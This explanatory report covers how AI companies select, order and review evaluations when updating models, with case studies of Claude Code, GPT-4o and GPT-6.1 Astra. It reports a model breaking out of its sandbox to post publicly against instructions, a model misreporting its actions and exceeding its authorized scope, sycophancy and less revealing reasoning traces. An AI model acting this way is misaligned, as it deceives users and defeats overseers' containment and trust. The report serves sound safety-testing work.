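The adjusted model is meant to behave as the trained model would. In the main experiment, the training data carried a hidden preference for a target (an animal, a person or a place) without appearing to mention it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favorite.

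| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted pandas and the UK well. It predicted a small rise for Reagan, but the trained model named him almost every time, and it got the direction wrong for New York. The researchers tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the real outcome, a company couldn't choose α this way before training. The method needed about a fifth of the computing time of training, but these results are too uneven to justify skipping a test.

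A company can also have people or another model read the data. Ye and colleagues used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight side effects, such as resisting shutdown. On 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63 percent of trials, when guessing would give 50 percent. A frontier model was right 86 percent of the time. The search favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people may do better on ordinary data. A company can easily get a frontier model's prediction and add a test if the model predicts a side effect. But the model was wrong about one time in seven, so a prediction of no side effect is a poor reason to drop a test.

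### Learning from past updates

Facebook's system needed many past changes to learn from. At 20,000 changes a week, three months would produce about 260,000 changes, and full results for a quarter of them would cover about 65,000. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, which gives only four updates.

Suppose an evaluation showed no regression after any of those four updates. If the chance of a regression after each update is p, the chance of four clean results is (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 53 percent. The company could therefore rule out only values of p higher than that. With 65,000 clean results, the limit would be about 0.005 percent.

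Companies train many more versions than they release. The small adjustments that OpenAI tests separately, for example, would be much better training data for a prediction model than its releases. It would help to run the full suite on a random sample of these adjustments, as Facebook did.

Plyusnin and colleagues found that their system could go six months without retraining and lose little accuracy, but that it could do worse on newly written parts of an app because it had no history for them. A system that selects evaluations would likewise have no history for a new kind of training data. Facebook's model also used the distance between a change and a test. The obvious equivalent for a language model is how closely the training data resembles the test prompt, but this would miss emergent misalignment, which appears in answers to prompts unlike the training data.

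### Removing one change at a time

When an update has several parts, a company can run an ablation, which means removing each part in turn and rerunning the tests. This shows which part caused a regression, so the company can drop that part and keep the others, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests.

The work required depends on the kind of update. Removing a line from a system prompt takes seconds, while removing a dataset usually means training the model again. For an update with ten parts, removing them one at a time requires ten extra versions. Testing every combination would require 1,024 versions in all.

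Removing parts one at a time can miss the cause when parts overlap. Suppose two lines in a system prompt both tell the model to be brief, and either is enough to make it leave out a safety warning. Removing either line alone doesn't restore the warning, so both appear harmless. Parts can also cause problems only when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o in 2025.

### A core suite that always runs

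Since none of these methods can show that a test is safe to skip, a company needs a core suite that runs after every update. The core should cover the most serious harms and a wide range of subjects. Selection can add tests to the core but not remove them.

Even a small core can reveal severe damage. If a model gives misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, as the retrained GPT-4o did on Betley and colleagues' questions, 14 answers are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Rare damage is much harder to find. Goodfire's Llama model gave one harmful answer in 10,000, and at that rate the same chance requires about 30,000 answers.

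The company can also run a random sample of the tests it would otherwise skip. Suppose it leaves out 300 tests, 12 of which the candidate would fail. A random sample of 30 would have about a 72 percent chance of including at least one of the 12. Over many updates, the company could use these samples to estimate how many failures its selection tends to miss. If time is short, the company must also decide which of the chosen tests to run first, which is the purpose of test prioritization.

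For the clarifying-question assistant, selecting evaluations by topic would pick the vague bookings and other incomplete requests. The core suite would add the poisoning messages, which nobody would have chosen based on the topic of the 2,000 training examples.

### What Anthropic's tests missed in Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 show how several small changes can get past a company's tests. The table gives the dates of the three changes that Anthropic blamed.

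| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result of tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Faster restarts | No fault found |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter replies | No regression found |

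The tests did detect the effect of the lower reasoning effort. Anthropic judged that the shorter waits were worth a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed. Better test selection wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

The second change was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude continued to work but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to reprocess text it would normally have stored.

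The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a long pause, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. An engineer could have worked out from the code which sessions the change would affect, but to catch the bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue for several turns. Rothermel and Harrold treat finding where tests are missing as a separate problem from selection, which can only choose among existing tests.

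The length limits are the clearest case of running too few tests. A new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Claude Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, engineers removed system prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

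A drop that small is easy to miss even with the right test. If it means a fall from 50 to 47 percent, detecting it would take about 4,400 answers from each version, by the earlier sample-size formula. Anthropic doesn't report the evaluation's size or how many others it ran, so the drop could be due to chance, though that is less likely because both models got worse.

The effects of the changes were also hard to tell apart. They affected different users on different dates, and the first two overlapped for 12 days, so the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems.

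Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will keep testing the effect of individual lines. In effect, it no longer relies on a narrow selection of evaluations for these changes. It will also limit changes meant for one model to that model. Any change that might make Claude less capable will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

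A broader suite would probably have caught the length limits, but not the idle-session bug unless it included a test with a long pause. To catch faults like that, Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code. When engineers tried giving the reviewer this access on the change that introduced the bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

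## Test prioritization: which evaluations to run first

Test prioritization means ordering tests so that the most important failures appear early. Unlike regression test selection, it drops no tests, so a poor order only delays the discovery of failures, as long as the company eventually runs every test. But if a deadline or budget cuts testing short, the order determines which tests the company skips. For example, a company with one night to run two days' worth of evaluations will skip most of them.

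### Scoring an order

Rothermel and colleagues proposed the standard measure in 1999. They called it the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. Suppose there are n tests and m faults, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. *How Different is Test Case Prioritization for Open and Closed Source Projects?* (2020) gives the formula as

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (nm) + 1/(2n)

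A higher score means earlier detection. If only one test reveals each fault, a random order scores 0.5 on average.

Suppose a suite has five tests, A to E, and the new version has three faults. Test B reveals fault 3, D reveals faults 2 and 3, and E reveals fault 1. In alphabetical order, faults 1, 2 and 3 are first revealed at positions 5, 4 and 2, so the average percentage of faults detected (APFD) is 1 − 11/15 + 1/10, or 0.37. In the order E, D, B, A, C, they are first revealed at positions 1, 2 and 2, and APFD rises to 1 − 5/15 + 1/10, or 0.77.

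For runs that stop early, *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021) describes a normalized version that also takes account of p, the share of faults found:

NAPFD = p − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (nm) + p/(2n)

A fault the run misses counts as position 0. If time runs out after three tests, the alphabetical order finds one fault and scores 0.23, while the better order finds all three and still scores 0.77.

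An average APFD over many updates can be misleading if it includes updates where no test failed. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) points out that some researchers scored APFD as 1 in those cases. If nine updates had no failures and a tenth had an APFD of 0.5, the average would be 0.95, even though the method did no better than a random order on the only update with failures.

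### Weighting by severity and cost

APFD treats a dangerous failure like a trivial one and a two-day test like a two-minute one. Rothermel worked with Elbaum and Malishevsky (2001), in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, on a version that corrects this, called APFDc. If fault i has severity fᵢ and test j costs tⱼ, *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform* (2018) gives a formula that simplifies to

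APFDc = 1 − (average time to find a fault, weighted by severity) / (total time)

The formula counts a fault as found halfway through the test that reveals it.

Suppose the company with the clarifying-question assistant has five evaluations, and the candidate would fail three of them.

| Evaluation | Hours | Failure | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 12 | None | |
| Vague bookings | 1 | None | |
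| Unit conversions | 1 | Needless questions | 1 |
| Writing style | 2 | Curt replies | 1 |
| Poisoning messages | 4 | Delayed emergency advice | 10 |

If the staff start with the poisoning messages, then run conversions and style, they find the three failures after 2, 4.5 and 6 hours. With the poisoning failure weighted 10 and the other two weighted 1 each, the average is (10 × 2 + 4.5 + 6)/12, or about 2.5 hours out of 20.

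| Order | APFD | APFDc |
|---|---|---|
| As listed above | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Conversions, style, poisoning, bookings, knowledge | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Poisoning, conversions, style, bookings, knowledge | 0.70 | 0.87 |

APFD gives the last two orders the same score, but APFDc gives a higher score to the one that finds the dangerous failure first. In this example, the best order runs the failing evaluations from highest to lowest severity per hour, which is 2.5 for poisoning, 1 for conversions and 0.5 for style.

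Before testing, nobody knows which evaluations will fail, so the staff have to estimate:

priority = chance of failure × severity / hours

A bad estimate of the chance of failure can push the test for a severe failure down the list. Suppose the staff estimate a 50 percent chance of failure for conversions and only 5 percent for poisoning, because none of the training examples mentioned an emergency. The priorities are then 0.5 and 0.125, so the test for needless questions runs before the test for delayed emergency advice.

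APFDc can also rank two orders wrongly if one takes longer to run. *Hierarchy-Aware Regression Test Prioritization* (Wang, Yi and colleagues) gives an example in which switching between groups of tests takes 30 units of time. One order finds two faults by times 20 and 110 and finishes at 120. The other finds them by 60 and 110 and finishes at 180. The slower order scores higher, 0.67 against 0.60, because its faults appear earlier as a share of its longer run. Dividing by 180 for both orders corrects the ranking by raising the faster one's score to 0.74. An AI company could have the same problem if it has to reload a model or rebuild an agent's test environment between evaluations, so it makes sense to group evaluations that share a setup.

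### What to order by

*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues) compares several ways of ordering tests for three large software projects: BMW's autonomous driving software, the code-quality tool Teamscale and the development platform GitLab. The table shows each method's average percentage of faults detected (APFD).

| Tests ordered by | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
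|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| A model trained on which tests and code programmers changed together | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity between the test's text and the changed code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Recent failures alone | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chance | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Past failures were the best guide to which tests would fail, but 39 percent of the tests that failed had no earlier failure on record. The failure history also has to be reliable. When Jungwirth and colleagues reversed 20 percent or more of the training labels, for BMW and Teamscale the model trained on failures fell behind the one trained on joint changes. Language models pass and fail tests partly by chance, so their test histories contain similar errors.

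Past test results are most misleading when an update introduces a new kind of harm. *Historical Value-Based Approach for Cost-cognizant Test Case Prioritization* (Park, Ryu and Baik) orders tests by their cost and the severity of their failures in the previous release. It assumes that neither changes much between releases, which it says is usually true. But the clarifying-question company's baseline model gave the right advice for all 280 detailed poisoning messages, so a ranking based on that record would put the poisoning tests near the bottom just before the first update that made them fail.

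Ordering by closeness to the change has the opposite weakness. It would put vague bookings first, where the staff already expect a difference. For the GPT-4o model that was trained to write insecure code and then gave violent advice, it would have put coding tests first. Ordering by severity protects against both mistakes because severity doesn't depend on the change. However, staff can only rate harms they have thought of, and a company that ordered by severity alone could spend its whole budget testing for catastrophic failures that almost never happen.

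Cheap tests are worth running early when they can show that something basic has broken. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports a controlled check in which a stray bracket was added to between 10 and 60 percent of a model's programs. The share of programs that could be parsed, which can be measured without a grader, fell to between 89.3 and 39.9 percent, but the score from a grader moved by at most 0.24 percentage points. That score, Pass@32, counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so it can stay high even when many attempts fail. Still, a company that always ran the cheapest tests first would leave expert review until last.

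The company can also run both versions on a few prompts from every evaluation, then prioritize the evaluations where their answers differ most. This uses evidence about the actual update, but a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If the candidate fails on 5 percent of an evaluation's prompts, a sample of ten has about a 60 percent chance of including no failures.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested a related idea on single models. Broadwater and Broadwater collected 5 answers to each of 5,694 safety prompts from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and then 150 per prompt in a separate run. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

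They then used the five-answer results and the prompts' wording to rank the 4,923 prompts that had looked safe. On Qwen, the top 10 percent contained 25.4 percent of the prompts that failed in the longer run. On Gemma 3n E4B, another small model, the figure was 18.7 percent. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to known failures did almost as well on Qwen. A tester who finds one dangerous answer should try similar prompts next, but most of the hidden failures were outside the top 10 percent. Some of the failures may have been false alarms, because one mistaken flag in 150 answers was enough to count as a failure, and the grader agreed with a human reviewer on only 80 percent of 200 answers.

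### Estimating a score from fewer questions

A company can also save time by running part of a benchmark and estimating the full score from it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on this approach. On several widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20 percent of the questions gave results close to those of the full set, largely because many questions test the same abilities.

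Testing on a sample of questions can save a lot of time. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) cut an estimated 200 days of testing to about 7 by using fixed random samples, including 280 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. It cites earlier work that estimated scores on about 14,000 MMLU questions from 100 carefully chosen ones, with an average error of about 2 percent.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses results from 30 earlier models to find the 5 percent of questions that best predict a model's score on the full benchmark. *MINCE* (2026) needs results from only seven earlier models. It simulates random samples of questions at different sizes, measures the largest gap from the full score at each size, and stops adding questions when the gap no longer shrinks much.

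*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a way to skip whole benchmarks by predicting their scores. In public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, two numbers per model explained over 90 percent of the variation on the benchmarks the models shared. The paper's tool, BenchPress, estimates those two numbers from a few scores and uses them to predict the rest. Its median error was 3.93 points with five benchmarks, and 4.83 points for 27 newly released models predicted only from earlier data.

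An error of that size is acceptable for roughly estimating a model's capability, but not for comparing two versions. The drop that led Anthropic to withdraw its length limits from Claude Code was only 3 percent. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models must score for a small sample to rank them correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten questions, no method could do this for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Closely matched models often required 250 questions, and at that sample size random selection did about as well as careful selection.

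### Why a reduced benchmark can miss a narrow regression

These methods choose questions that together reproduce an overall score or ranking. They tend to leave out questions that every earlier model answered correctly, because those don't help with this. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, discards questions on which past models' results barely vary. The discarded questions include those that every past model got right, where a new regression would be easiest to see because any failure would be new.

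Adaptive testing has the same weakness. It chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, often using item response theory, which comes from the design of exams. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The question's information, meaning how much it helps to estimate θ, is a²P(1 − P). This is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. With the same a, a question that the model should get right 99 percent of the time provides only about 4 percent as much information (0.0099 against 0.25). An adaptive test would therefore rarely ask about the bleach. The theory also treats ability as a single number, so good answers about other subjects would lead it to predict good advice about poison.

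Random samples can miss a narrow regression too. Suppose a suite of 1,000 questions includes ten about poisoning, and the candidate newly fails all ten. If nothing else changes, the full score falls by one percentage point, which is less than the typical error of the estimates above. A random sample of 100 questions has about a 35 percent chance of including none of the ten. Taking 20 questions from each subject, as *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* did with MMLU-Pro, guarantees some coverage of every subject. But 20 answers from each version are enough to reliably detect only a very large change, such as a fall from 90 to about 50 percent.

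Reduced benchmarks are better suited to checking general ability. The company could use one for its 12-hour knowledge evaluation and use the time saved to run the poisoning messages in full.

### When to stop

A stopping rule specifies when there is enough evidence to end an evaluation early. Running an ordinary significance test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result causes too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent.

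A sequential test avoids this. Suppose the staff want to know whether the candidate is no worse than the baseline or so much worse that three quarters of all flips are negative. They start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.5 (0.75/0.5) for each negative flip and by 0.5 (0.25/0.5) for each positive flip. They stop when the score reaches 20, and report a regression, or when it falls to 1/20, and conclude that the candidate isn't that much worse. If one of the two descriptions is exactly right, either conclusion has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, however often they check.

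Eight negative flips in a row would end the test (1.5⁸ ≈ 26), as would five positive flips in a row. If about 63 percent of flips are negative, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test can take a very long time. Ling and colleagues also warn that comparing closely matched models may require almost the full benchmark.

If the candidate clearly fails on poisoning messages, the company can return it for retraining at once, though running the other evaluations would show what else to fix. Stopping after good results is riskier, because a candidate that does well on bookings may still fail on poisoning messages. The stopping rule should therefore apply to each evaluation separately.

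### Starting slow tests early

The priority formula assumes that tests run one after another. In practice, clinicians can review answers while computers run other evaluations, so a slow test may need to start first even if it ranks lower.

Suppose the company has ten days to decide about the release. Its automated evaluations take 20 hours, a clinicians' review takes six days, and a trial of the assistant as an agent on long tasks takes eight days. To meet the deadline, the trial must start by the end of day 2 and the review by the end of day 4. If both start on the first day, everything can finish in eight days. If the company waits for the trial to end before sending answers to the clinicians, it needs 14 days.

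Adaptive testing can make such delays worse because each round has to wait for the previous one. Sending clinicians 50 answers at once may take less time than sending several smaller batches in turn, even if the batches contain fewer answers in total.

The company should still run a few quick checks before starting the slow tests, so that clinicians don't spend days on a candidate that returns empty replies. A failure in the automated evaluations can also make the slow tests' results out of date. If the staff retrain the candidate on day 5 to fix the poisoning advice, the agent trial will have tested a version that nobody plans to release, and there won't be time to repeat it before the deadline.

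## Deciding which differences a person must review

Comparing two versions of a model on thousands of prompts usually produces more differences than people have time to read, so a company has to choose which ones to review. It also has to decide in advance what happens if a reviewer objects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, even though some of its testers had doubts about the update.

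### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the GPT‑4o update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. It combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased the flattery.

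The updated model did more than flatter. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, OpenAI had this evidence:

| Source of evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Live comparison (A/B test) with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off |
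| Evaluation of flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether a few people's unease should outweigh good metrics, and it relied on the metrics.

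The live comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn those ratings. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also do better in the comparison.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. At least part of the problem may therefore have come from the system message rather than the weights.

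### What OpenAI does now

Before the update, the evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track its progress. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat these behaviors, and problems with reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when a live comparison looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to announce even subtle updates.

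The process now starts before employees can use a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model it released on September 3, describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass first, followed by a period of restricted use. Automatic monitors check the model's work and alert people who can stop it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

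OpenAI also turns failures into tests. After pausing the long-running model that had gotten past its existing evaluations in 2026, the company wrote new ones based on what had gone wrong. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations made the model behave more safely in use.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behavior. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations,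 one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its actions.

Other evidence favored a release. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, and Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. But OpenAI concluded that it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

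A regression of this kind doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 disclosed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI may have decided differently about GPT-6.1 Astra because of a larger regression, a more capable model or the incidents of that summer.

### Six properties that call for review

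A company can decide which differences need a person by checking six properties. The table applies them to the clarifying-question assistant's answers about poisoning.

| Property | Question for the staff | Poisoning answers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the worst plausible result? | A child could die |
| Breadth | How many people and kinds of request could it affect? | Any short message about an emergency |
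| Grader uncertainty | How often is the grader wrong or inconsistent on such answers? | Unknown, and it may reward the question as helpful |
| Irreversibility | Can anyone undo the harm? | No |
| Conflict between signals | Do tests, users and experts disagree? | Yes, because the original suite showed a net gain |
| Declaration | Did the developers predict this change in writing before testing? | No, they predicted questions only for vague requests |

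The severity of a difference depends on where people use the model as well as on what it tells them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* sorts failures into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. If an assistant is meant only to explain how to use clinical research software, a diagnosis counts as out-of-scope advice and may break regulations even when it is correct, so a grader that checked only medical accuracy would miss the failure.

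A mild problem can become serious when it affects many people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even a small change in how readily it agreed with people could affect millions of conversations.

A grader can be more uncertain about one model than another. GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, according to Astra's system card. This gives graders less evidence, so a company comparing the two models should have people review more of the doubtful cases.

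OpenAI's long-running model caused irreversible harm during a test. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were for participants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The consequences were mild, but posting customers' data would have been just as permanent.

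Conflicting results need review because at least one may be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update in ChatGPT, reports such a conflict. In simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 percent to 90.1 percent, so the share of unacceptable ones tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users. It released the update and promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results differed.

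Both results could be correct, since the simulated users were far more difficult than typical ones. The live test could also have been too small to detect the problem. If unacceptable replies tripled from 1 to 3 in 10,000 messages, a company would need about 78,000 messages from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 1 to 3 in a million, it would need about 7.9 million. A reviewer should therefore check whether the live test could have detected the problem before taking its result as reassurance.

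For the last property, developers write down which behaviors they expect to change, in which direction and on which requests, before anyone sees the test results. Differences that match the prediction need only a brief check, and a person reviews the rest. The prediction has to be specific. OpenAI's April 2025 aim of a more intuitive personality could have covered almost any change in tone, including flattery. In the clarifying-question case, "asks more questions" would wrongly cover the poisoning answers, but a person would review them if the prediction were "asks for a missing time, place or number in booking requests".

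Any severe or irreversible difference should go to a person. For the others, the company has to weigh the benefit of a review against its cost. (Some changes may also need review for legal reasons, whatever their effect on answers.)

### The expected-loss rule

A person should review a difference when

p × C × d > R

where p is the chance that the difference would cause harm after release, C is the cost of that harm, d is the chance that a review would catch it in time to prevent it, and R is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that a review can be expected to prevent. The table applies the rule to three differences, with invented numbers and a review that costs $100.

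| Difference | p | C | d | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tables in answers | 10% | $500 | 90% | $45 |
| Agreement with false beliefs rises from 4% to 5% | 50% | $400,000 | 8% | $16,000 |
| One unauthorized deletion in 10,000 agent runs | 30% | $350,000 | 60% | $63,000 |

If an updated model uses more tables, a reviewer would easily notice them, but most users wouldn't mind, so the review isn't worth $100. It would be worth $100 to a company whose app displays only plain text. If its customers couldn't read the model's answers, the cost might be $50,000 and the chance of harm close to 100 percent.

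**Agreement with false beliefs.** Suppose a million conversations a day involve a false belief. If the new version agrees with the belief one percentage point more often, it gives 10,000 more bad answers a day. At an average harm of $1 each, these total $400,000 over the 40 days until the next version. Under the rule, this clearly justifies a review, but reading a few answers is a poor way to do it, because eight randomly chosen answers to such prompts have only about an 8 percent chance of including any of the additional bad ones. The reviewer should look at the measured rates and, if they are uncertain, ask for a larger test. Detecting a rise from 4 to 5 percent takes about 6,700 answers from each version.

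Suppose the updated agent makes one deletion in 10,000 test runs and the baseline makes none. A significance test wouldn't flag this difference, because McNemar's statistic is 1²/1 = 1, well below the 3.84 needed. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. If customers run the agent 100,000 times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means ten deletions a day, which at $5,000 each would cost $350,000 a week. A person should therefore read the whole run to find out which actions the agent treated as permitted, then have both versions repeat the task.

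Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but a company can often decide anyway. Rearranging the rule gives a break-even chance of harm, p = R/(C × d), above which a review is worthwhile. For the deletion it is about 0.05 percent, so a review is worthwhile even if the staff think the chance of harm is only 1 in 1,000. For the tables it is about 22 percent.

The rule is less useful when the possible harm is enormous. If C is $10 billion, a review that catches half of such problems is worth $100 even at a 1 in 50 million chance of harm, and nobody can estimate chances that small. Almost every difference would then qualify, so staff would have to rank them. The rule also depends on the company always being able to buy another review. When reviewers are fully booked, each new review displaces another, so staff should choose the differences with the largest expected saving per hour of reading.

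### Grouping and ranking the differences

Many differences are examples of the same change, so reading them in random order wastes time. Compiler testers had this problem with fuzzers, programs such as Csmith that generate random test inputs. A fuzzer can produce thousands of failures overnight, and some bugs cause thousands of times as many failures as others. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) reports that compiler developers at several companies stopped using Csmith even though it was still finding bugs, because sorting through the failures took too long.

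Their solution is to put dissimilar failures first. They define a distance d(x, y) between any two failures, such as the number of characters a person would have to add, delete or replace to turn one test program into the other. The next failure on the list is always the one farthest from everything already listed:

next = the x with the largest value of min d(x, y), taken over all y already on the list

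This is called furthest point first. Suppose a company has five differences. Three are about tables and are 0.1 apart. One is a colder tone, 0.6 from the tables. The last is a question in reply to an emergency, 0.9 from the tables and 0.8 from the tone. If the list starts with a table, the emergency comes next because it is 0.9 away. The colder tone comes third because it is 0.6 from the nearest difference already listed, while the other tables are only 0.1 from the first. These three reviews cover all three kinds of change, which three random reviews would do 30 percent of the time.

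Chen and colleagues tested the method on 28 bugs in a JavaScript engine and 46 in the C compiler GCC. In the JavaScript engine, the first 15 failures on the ranked list revealed 11 different bugs, while 15 failures picked at random would reveal about 5. The table compares how quickly a developer would see every bug.

| Program and type of bug | Bugs | Speedup over random order |
|---|---|---|
| GCC, crashes | 11 | 32 times |
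| JavaScript engine, all types | 28 | 4.6 times |
| GCC, wrong results | 35 | 2.6 times |

The gain was largest for crashes, which usually come with an error message. Most regressions in a language model's answers are more like compiled programs that give wrong results without an error message.

The researchers first tried clustering, in which software sorts the failures into groups and a person reads one from each. It was slower, and even the best clustering missed at least 15 of the 35 bugs that made GCC produce wrong results. They think clustering suits groups of similar size, while a fuzzer produces a few huge groups and many one-off failures. Regehr, in *Fuzzers Need Taming*, adds that the one-off failures are likely to be interesting.

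The ranking can also put known problems last. If developers label a few failures as already known, the ranking treats them as already listed, so similar failures move down. A company could do the same with the changes its developers declared in advance. The poisoning answers would need careful handling, because they also contain questions and might move down with the restaurant bookings.

The ranking worked well only after another tool had shortened each test. The original JavaScript tests averaged over 100,000 characters, and the shortened ones averaged 68. On the long versions, most ways of measuring distance did little better than random order, and many did worse, because irrelevant text hid the similarities. But shortening can change which bug a test triggers, as it did for 23 percent of the JavaScript tests. For a language model, a company could reduce each pair of answers to a sentence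 about what changed, then check that the sentence describes the answers accurately.

Outliers are also less reliable in language models than in compilers, where a strange failure is still a failure. A strange answer may be a chance result that the model will never repeat, so the company should rerun it several times before giving it to an expert. Distance also doesn't measure harm, so ranking by distance alone could put a switch to British spelling ahead of the poisoning answers. It makes sense to sort by severity first and use distance to add variety within each level.

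### 12,000 differences and 1,200 reviews

Suppose a company compares two versions of a model on 100,000 prompts and flags 12,000 pairs of answers as different in more than wording. Its staff have 100 hours for review, enough to read 1,200 pairs at five minutes each. Software sorts the 12,000 pairs into 150 groups, and the staff read eight from each.

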